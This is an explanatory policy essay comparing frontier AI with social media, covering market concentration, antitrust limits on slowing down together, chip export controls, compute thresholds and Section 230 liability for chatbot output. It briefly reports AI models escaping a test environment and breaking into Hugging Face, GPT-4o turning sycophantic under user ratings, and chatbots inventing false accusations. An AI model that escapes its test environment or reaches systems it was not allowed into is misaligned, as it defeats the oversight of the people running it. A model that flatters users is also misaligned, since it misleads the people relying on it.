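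The leaders' advantage does not last long. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball expects the cost of an expensive AI capability to fall to about a tenth within roughly a year, as training methods become more efficient and computing gets cheaper. If that applies to training, a follower could match a $1 billion model a year later for $100 million. A follower with 10 million users would then spend $10 per user, the same as a leader with 100 million users. High fixed costs therefore limit the number of companies at the frontier much more than the number just behind it.

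Open-weight models lower the barrier further, because a company that downloads one pays nothing to train it. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on November 4, 2026. By December 3, the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones.

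Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times the cost. Many customers would accept the lower score at that price, which limits what Anthropic can charge for routine work. For the hardest tasks, customers have far fewer alternatives, and those who avoid Chinese models for security reasons have fewer still. Open-weight models also cost money to train, and companies that cannot recover that cost may stop publishing them.

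### Whether AI is gaining network effects

AI companies could still gain the kind of advantage Facebook had. One possible source is **usage data**. If conversations with users help a developer improve its next AI model, every user benefits from the others, and n in the model becomes the total number of users. But the millionth similar conversation adds little, and feedback can make an AI model worse, as OpenAI found when users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o overly flattering. Anthropic now reports more revenue than OpenAI, even though ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. This would be hard to explain if usage data gave the most popular chatbot a decisive advantage.

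A chatbot that remembers its user is harder to leave. This is a switching cost and not a network effect, because remembering one person's allergies doesn't make the chatbot more useful to other people.

Agents could create a true network effect if they had to deal with one another. If OpenAI's shopping agent could bargain only with sellers who also used OpenAI's agents, buyers and sellers would each join to reach the other. So far, the industry has moved toward common standards. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year.

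The most likely source of network effects in frontier AI is an app ecosystem. Since October 2025, OpenAI has let other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT. Users attract developers, whose apps attract more users. The same process left the smartphone market with only two major operating systems. If developers begin to build for ChatGPT and ignore its rivals, regulators should treat it as an early sign that users are becoming trapped.

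For now, these network effects look weak compared with those of social media. A person can try a rival chatbot and get nearly its full value without persuading anyone else to use it too. Switching is more work for businesses that have built software around one model, since they have to test whether another model does the job as well.

### Remedies for each kind of concentration

Two popular remedies for social media are data portability, a right to take one's data to another service, and interoperability, which lets users of different services communicate. The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Meta to open WhatsApp to other messaging services since March 2024. In the first example, interoperability would remove the 8-unit disadvantage by letting the user reach all 100 contacts from either platform, but neither remedy makes it cheaper to train a model.

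| Measure | Social media | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability | Makes leaving easier, but friends stay behind | Lets users take a chatbot's memories elsewhere |
| Interoperability | Lets users reach friends from a rival platform | Lets agents and apps work with any model |
| Blocking mergers | Might have kept Instagram independent | Keeps existing developers separate, but creates no new ones |
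| Publicly funded computing | Does little about network effects | Lowers the cost of training for newcomers |

Portability and interoperability may still be worth requiring for AI before app ecosystems and saved memories make it hard for users to switch. They cost less to build into a new product than to add to an old one, and requiring them would do little harm if network effects never appeared.

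Merger control is less certain to work. In the CSIS paper, Michael Frank notes that US agencies only have to show that a merger may substantially lessen competition. Yet in 2023 the FTC failed to stop Meta from buying the virtual reality company Within, and failed to get a court order blocking Microsoft's purchase of the game maker Activision Blizzard. Frank concludes that Congress must either accept this mixed record or change the law.

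Breaking up a company would also have different effects in the two industries. Splitting Instagram from Facebook would leave two platforms, each with its existing feed and hundreds of millions of users. If a court split an AI developer with 100 million users in half, and each half trained its own $1 billion model, the training cost per user would double from $10 to $20. The split would also add a competitor to a race that many of the AI companies' employees already consider too fast.

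### Supervising a small number of developers

A small number of developers makes a regulator's work easier. Ball argues that a government can understand what a few frontier companies are doing without a huge increase in staff, and that their safety practices are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. The government can also supervise each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, which Ball favors because developers constantly alter their models and because this approach covers models used only internally.

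This advantage is temporary. If a new ability becomes ten times cheaper within a year, smaller developers will soon have it too, including some that no regulator is watching. Ball describes supervision of the frontier as a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do.

Having so few frontier developers gives each one more political power. A government that relies on three suppliers for its most capable AI will find it hard to suspend one of them. Regulators also get much of their information from the companies, and their staff may hope to work there. These are reasons to give a regulator secure funding and its own technical experts. Having more developers would reduce each one's influence, but regulators would have more laboratories to inspect and more companies would be afraid of falling behind.

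### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Developers could respond to that fear by slowing down together, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. On September 12, the day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with its call to slow down. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they cite July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

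The plaintiffs object to private companies restraining one another, which they call a "shortcut". Their lead lawyer argues that leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" is itself dangerous. The plaintiffs do not object if each company decides by itself to slow down, or if the companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, since four executives can share an opinion without promising one another anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed down at different times and given different reasons, which looks more like separate decisions than a common plan. But if the companies did make a firm agreement, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead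 to unsafe work.

Amodei had foreseen the problem in the September essay and asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

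A waiver's value depends on which kinds of cooperation it covers. If one developer tells another how a model escaped from a test environment, both can improve their security, and customers lose nothing. Guidance from regulators may be enough to reassure the companies' lawyers about such exchanges. An agreement to postpone the next model by six months is much harder to defend, because it delays a product that people want to buy. Yet postponement is what would relieve the pressure to race, and a waiver narrow enough to satisfy Hawley would probably not allow it.

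Companies can avoid some of the risk by sharing information through a third party, which Ball considers necessary. Frank describes a model from aviation, where airlines and manufacturers report incidents to Mitre, a nonprofit research organization, which circulates them anonymously. METR already has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to warn one company about a problem it found at the other, if its agreements allowed that. But voluntary sharing doesn't always work. Many businesses joined a US government program for exchanging information about cyber threats, but few supplied anything useful.

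Legislation is a safer way to slow development itself than a private agreement between companies. If a law required every frontier developer to pass the same security tests before training a more capable model, the delay would not depend on companies making an agreement or trusting their rivals' promises.

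## Chips as a point of control

A law that makes developers pass security tests before training is useful only if a regulator can find out who is training a large model. A regulator could do that through hardware, because frontier models need thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make, whereas a social media platform could start on a rented server.

### The supply chain

Making an advanced AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Chip factories use these machines to make processors designed by other companies, above all Nvidia. Packaging companies then join each processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The finished chips go to data centers, whose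 owners use them or rent them to cloud customers.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects the percentages below, which date from 2020 to 2023. Nvidia's share has probably fallen since, because Google and Amazon also train models on chips of their own design.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with power |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (100%) | Netherlands, United States |
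| Advanced chip fabrication for other companies | TSMC (about 90%), Samsung (about 10%) | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Design of data-center graphics chips | Nvidia (over 90%) | United States |
| Data centers | Many owners | The host country, and the United States through chip licenses |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States, host countries |

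The United States appears in every row because it claims export-control authority over many foreign products that depend on American technology. Axios' *Commerce Department hits China with sweeping export controls* (2024) reports that American firms had avoided earlier controls by shipping chipmaking tools to China from other countries, so in December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its rules to tools made abroad. The new controls covered 24 types of equipment and high-bandwidth memory. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, countries such as Japan and the Netherlands could gain exemptions by adopting similar controls. American power over lithography therefore depends partly on Dutch cooperation.

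### Why compute is easier to govern than software

Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make it easier to govern than AI's other ingredients:

- **Detectability.** A large AI data center can cover several football fields and needs a great deal of power and cooling. Satellites can photograph most of them, though an owner might hide one underground or inside a factory.
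- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, a method of encryption.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. They have no comparable measure of a research team's talent.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A government can reach most of the world's advanced chips through a few companies.

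Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. They rate a trained model "low" on detectability and quantifiability, because a copy can run on relatively few chips almost anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI has an ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but a model can be copied without training it again, whereas every new bomb needs more uranium.

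Social media had no scarce ingredient of this kind. Facebook's first servers were like those of any other website, so governments and companies that wanted to restrain a platform put pressure on the services between it and its users:

- **App stores:** Apple and Google removed the platform Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol.
- **Payment systems:** Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020. Within days, the site took down millions of videos from unverified users.
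- **Network blocking:** Brazil's Supreme Court had internet providers block X for more than a month in 2024, until the company obeyed its orders.

These levers can quickly cut a platform off from its users, but they cannot stop anyone from building one. An app store could likewise remove a chatbot, but that would not affect a model that its developer uses only internally, whereas chip controls can take effect before the model exists.

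### How many chips a large training run needs

The number of chips for a training run is:

N = C / (R × u × T)

Here C is the total compute, R is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, u is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer wants to use 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the developer achieves 40 percent of that for 100 days:

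N = 10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 chips

With half as many chips, the run would take 200 days. With chips five times as fast, the developer would need only 5,800.

If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the whole run draws about 40 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centers had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023. The run would fit inside any of those, and a satellite image could not show whether the data center was training a model or storing photographs. To find the run, a regulator would need records from the chip seller or the data center's owner.

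### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, mainly for national security reasons. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that officials writing the first rules underestimated how far developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Those rules also relied too heavily on a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could evade by selling chips with adjustable speeds.

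Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly twenty years the US government did not regard cloud computing as an export. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the bill still had to pass the Senate.

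In November, the Commerce Department used its existing power over the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips.

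Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 16-bit operations per second scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit is equal to:

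12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

A customer with 750 such chips would need more than ten years to complete the 10^26 run, so the rule applies well before a customer could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Companies cannot avoid it just by dividing the chips among several sites, because the limit also covers data centers linked to work as one.

The rule took effect on November 19, and data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license, so it is too early to measure its impact. Malaysia, which has a lot to lose, has already told its data centers to comply. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021.

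Evidence on the older controls is mixed. In early 2025, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule that would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, but it did not replace the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia also sold China $2.4 billion of older Hopper products under license in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, enough for two training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

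Ball still thinks the controls worked reasonably well at holding back China's AI industry, but concedes that they will not stop China from developing frontier models. The controls may be part of the reason Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, but American companies also had a head start and more money.

The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank posts in a social media feed, because the bureau thinks they "do not pose the same national security threat." That judgment concerns military danger, not harm to teenagers. The exemption also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and inspectors who only count chips could not tell which they were being used for.

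### Reports from cloud providers

Data center owners know which customers rent thousands of chips at once, so governments could require the owners to report large training runs. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before there was much evidence of what such reports achieve.

A separate plan would have made cloud providers check their customers' identities, as banks do. It was still a proposal in December 2024, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). The November rule makes data centers investigate who owns their customers, but its purpose is to find companies from China and other embargoed countries. An American developer could rent 29,000 chips from an American cloud provider without triggering the rule.

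This is a strange gap for safety policy, since the developers closest to the frontier are American. A general duty to report would cost providers little, because they already record usage for billing. It would also cover models that companies never release. The reports would have to stay confidential, since they could reveal a developer's plans to its rivals.

### Checks on where chips are

A chip's location matters because export licenses name a destination and smugglers can resell the chip elsewhere. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some mechanism for detecting the diversion of exported AI chips. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism from several options, including inspections and electronic "pings".

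A ping measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so the answer sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because a busy network can also cause delay. The method also requires that nobody can extract the chip's secret code and use it to respond from another machine.

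People in the industry have disagreed about whether this is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's staff saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. It already offers customers a monitoring tool that can indicate which country their chips are in.

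By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Negotiators were considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in the final text, which was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March draft gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and called for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection to periodic inspections is sound, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

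Even a perfect location check would not prevent remote use. A chip can stay in Malaysia, as its license requires, while a company in China trains a model on it.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The EU sets the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26 FLOP, as does New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027. With the chips in the example, a 100-day run would need about 2,900 chips to cross the EU threshold and about 29,000 to cross the American thresholds.

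The DSA's threshold is based on the number of users, so it takes effect only after a product has spread. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which makes compute a better trigger for a rule that must apply early, such as a duty to test a model before anyone uses it.

A threshold determines who has duties but does not by itself make any model safer. As technology changes, it can assign those duties badly. Ball warns that, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will eventually cover small firms that cannot afford to comply. California reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

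The opposite problem is that dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Ball puts improvements in the efficiency of algorithms at around 400 percent a year. Suppose, cautiously, that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a quarter each year:

| Years later | Compute for the same ability | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 7,200 |
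| 2 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 450 |

After one year, the model would no longer meet California's definition. After two, it would fall below the EU's threshold, and after three a developer could train it with fewer chips than the November export rule allows. This is an extrapolation, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has trained an efficient model in practice. Its V3 model took about two months to train on 2,048 Nvidia chips and used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

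Ball adds that early thresholds would have missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training run. SB 53 partly addresses this by also counting the compute used for later training.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and advise governments to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. The EU has some flexibility, because the Commission can change the threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Governments could sensibly use compute as a first filter. Developers would have to test a model after a large training run, and would have further duties if the tests showed it was dangerous, whatever its size.

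### Ways around the hardware

Developers can reach a high level of ability without a large run if they have access to a stronger model. In "distillation", they train a smaller model on the stronger one's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written with the help of its R1 model, to improve several smaller ones. A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

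Tokens are the fragments of text a model processes. If each example averaged 5,000 tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters would need:

6 × 70 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about one 60,000th of California's threshold, and eight of the chips in the example could finish it in a week. The smaller model also needed its own original training, and distillation does not usually reproduce all of the stronger model's abilities. But chip controls are almost useless against distillation. The stronger model's developer is better placed to notice someone collecting huge numbers of the model's answers.

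A training threshold also doesn't count the compute used to run a model. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 percent of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success, with no further training. Those attempts still need chips, so export controls can limit heavy use and cloud records can reveal it. Ball notes that many supporters of export controls now defend them on the grounds that China may be able to train a frontier model but lack the chips to run it throughout its economy.

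Chips are easier to smuggle in small quantities than in large ones. At eight chips per server, 29,000 chips fill about 3,600 servers, which need a building and a power supply after they cross the border. A few hundred chips are far easier to hide and would be enough to run a stolen or open-weight model.

China can also make its own chips. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although US controls had aimed to keep China from making chips more advanced than 14 or 16 nanometers. Making AI chips in large numbers is harder than making phone processors, especially without EUV machines. If Chinese AI chips were a third as fast as those in the example, a training run of 10^26 operations would need 87,000 of them, which would be expensive but not impossible.

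Some developers try to train models without a large data center. Ball cites INTELLECT-1, which volunteers and companies trained in 2024 on computers spread across several continents. Training its 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/1,700 of California's threshold. So far, decentralized training has challenged the idea of total control more than it has hindered oversight of frontier models.

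The release of model weights is the most important limit on using chips as a point of control against irreversible harm, because people who download the weights do not have to repeat the training run that regulators could have seen. The November rule also removed the only US export control on model weights, which was part of the Biden-era rule that the government had never enforced.

### Concentrated power and rival supply chains

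Whoever controls chips has power over other people's use of AI. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to five countries but exempts American-owned companies there that meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud provider must therefore apply to Washington for a license that an American-owned competitor does not need if it meets those requirements. Security may justify this difference, but the rule also favors American business.

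Proposals to build controls into chips raise a more serious worry. Ball argues that a chip that could report on its own computations would be at best a security hole and at worst a backdoor through which a government could watch all AI computing. Chinese hackers have already broken into American telephone networks, partly through systems that US law required for police wiretaps.

Sastry and colleagues accept much of Ball's objection. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy by technical means, reviewing the controls regularly and giving affected companies legal safeguards. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve the riskiest training runs, so that no single government or company decides. These safeguards answer the objection better for some measures than for others. A location check discloses where a chip is, but a system that inspects computations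 could expose a company's secrets or a user's private conversations. Governments should start with measures like location checks and demand much stronger reasons for inspecting computations.

Ball also objects that controls encourage the countries they target to build their own supply chains. American restrictions appear to have led China to invest more in chips, and once it has a complete industry, Washington can no longer use chips as leverage. Ball considers that outcome inevitable. Each gap in the controls also creates pressure to extend them. In about two years, the Biden administration went from restricting a few products to proposing worldwide license requirements.

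Supporters can reply that a rival supply chain takes a long time to build. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which is why the United States restricts chipmaking tools as well as chips. Both sides may be right, in which case the controls delay China now but will work less well later. The delay then matters mainly if governments use it to achieve something lasting, such as better security for model weights or an agreement on inspections. This objection applies less to domestic reporting rules, because an American developer is unlikely to switch to inferior Chinese chips just to avoid filing a report.

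### Counting runs and judging models

Regulators with good records could know that a developer was using 29,000 chips for a training run, where the chips were and roughly when the run would finish. They could slow the run by withholding chips. Social media regulators never had such early notice of a product, so anyone reasoning only from their experience would underestimate what governments can do about frontier AI.

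A regulator would learn very little about a model from those records. Two training runs of the same size could produce a cautious medical assistant and a model skilled at hacking, and the same model could do both jobs for different customers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was not using smuggled chips or hiding a data center. A regulator with a complete register of OpenAI's hardware would have known which company to inspect, but would still have needed to examine the test environment and the models' behavior to see the danger.

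## Liability and content moderation applied to AI output

A regulator who finds a dangerous fault in a model still has to determine who is liable for the harm. Under American law, liability for harmful material on social media depends mainly on who wrote it, which is easy to establish for a Facebook post and much harder for a chatbot's reply.

### From Stratton Oakmont to the split over feeds

The central sentence of Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a user libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but not Facebook. If Facebook's staff had helped write the post, the neighbor could sue both.

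The law grew out of a New York case. In 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. A judge ruled the next year that Prodigy counted as a publisher because it screened its message boards for offensive posts. Its rival CompuServe had won a similar case in 1991 because it screened nothing. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), an opinion of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, says such rulings created "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content." Fear of liability might also have led Prodigy to delete a useful warning, since Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

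Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. In 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many abusive calls and repeatedly asked AOL to remove the posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. The judges feared that services would otherwise delete whatever anyone complained about. *Section 230*, Holmes's overview for Congress, calls the case influential and says courts have since used the law to block a wide variety of lawsuits.

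A modern feed chooses what each user sees, whereas AOL did not pick an audience for the T-shirt posts. The Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had treated curated feeds as the platforms' own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that the recommendation was therefore also TikTok's own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for information that others provide. The court left open whether TikTok would have been protected if Nylah had found the video by searching.

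Calvert (2026) argues in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that a constitutional right to arrange other people's posts does not turn those posts into the platform's own speech. The objection is a good one for the video, since a bookseller who puts a novel in the window has not written it. But Nylah's mother also sued over the recommendation, which no user made.

Other courts disagree with the Third Circuit. Walker (2026) describes *M.P. v. Meta*, in which the Fourth Circuit held Meta immune although Facebook's software had allegedly steered Dylann Roof toward white supremacist material before he committed the 2015 Charleston massacre. SIIA and CCIA (2026), two technology industry associations, argue that recommending is a traditional job of editors and that companies keep their protection when software does it. In April 2026, two Ninth Circuit judges wrote that they would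 read the law more narrowly. In August, Meta asked the Supreme Court to take up the law's central sentence in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

This dispute matters less for chatbots than for feeds. Even under the Fourth Circuit's view, the protection is for arranging what other people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes new sentences.

### A repost, a false accusation and a summary

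Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a fake photograph of a mayor taking a bribe and posts it on Facebook. For Facebook, the user is another information content provider, so Section 230 applies as it would to any post. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* calls this clear, but treats whether Section 230 covers the chatbot's developer as an open question. The answer for Facebook could change if the user had made the picture with Meta's own image generator, because Meta might then be partly responsible for creating it.

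If someone asks a chatbot about a mayor and it invents a bribery conviction, Section 230 is hard to apply because no other provider supplied the accusation. No user wrote it, and it may appear nowhere in the training data.

A summary is the closest case. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines the services it covers to include providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." That definition helps a chatbot company show that it is covered, but the law protects it only for information that comes from someone else. If a newspaper's website falsely reports that the mayor took a bribe and the chatbot repeats this accurately, the company has a reasonable claim to protection. If the site reports an acquittal and the chatbot turns it into a conviction, the chatbot introduced the error. A summary that mentions the trial but leaves out the acquittal falls between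 these cases, and courts would have to judge how much the omission changed the meaning.

### Whether the developer is a co-author

The argument that a developer is at least a co-author rests on the words "in whole or in part." The developer selects the training data, trains the model to answer in a certain way and sells the result. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, says it does not protect chatbots' output, according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch took the same view in a 2023 hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

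Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that developers should not be able to defend a false statement by saying the model only "remixes" what other people wrote, if the plaintiff can prove that the statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Developers have a better argument when the user supplies the accusation and the model only words it, as when someone asks a chatbot to write a letter calling a neighbor a thief. In a 2008 case about a housing website, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the service had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. By that test, the developer might keep its protection for the letter but not for a conviction the chatbot invented.

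There is also a policy argument for protecting AI developers under Section 230. A developer cannot read every answer in advance, just as Prodigy could not read every post. If any error could lead to a trial, developers might stop their models from discussing named people at all, including politicians whose records voters need to examine. But even without Section 230, a plaintiff must prove the ordinary elements of a claim, which in defamation usually include fault.

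In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and never published it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because a reader who had seen its warnings would not have taken the answer as fact, and because Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a developer might avoid raising Section 230 in such a case because it can win without risking a ruling that removes the protection for everyone.

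A business that loses customers may have a stronger case than Walters. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025. It alleged that customers canceled contracts after Google's AI-written search summaries wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River.

### Rulings on AI tools and bills in Congress

Courts have said more about platforms' AI tools than about chatbots. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that a federal court in California let X keep its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court found that using AI to improve or rewrite advertisements might fall outside Section 230. Advertisers sometimes write only a rough draft and leave the wording to the platform. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that if other courts follow a March 2026 ruling,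 platforms may lose Section 230 protection for ads that their tools produce.

How plaintiffs describe the tool can decide the case. Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, reports that a judge dismissed claims over ads by scammers who impersonated financial professionals because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the ads. A summary by the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), reports that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case. This affects which claims may proceed, but the plaintiffs may still lose.

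Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects AI output. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a 2023 bill, would have excluded generative AI from that protection (Fortune, 2025). In December 2023, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a full vote. In 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal liability law. The exceptions to Section 230 that the Ninth Circuit listed in August 2026 covered matters such as federal crime, intellectual property and sex trafficking, but not AI.

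Hawley's 2023 bill was too broad. It would have removed Section 230 protection for any claim involving a service's use of generative AI, so a forum that used a language model to filter spam might have become liable for its users' posts. A narrower bill would remove protection only for what the model generates.

### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company built its product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap had designed the filter and the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

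In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury accepted a similar argument about addiction. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube followed within a week.

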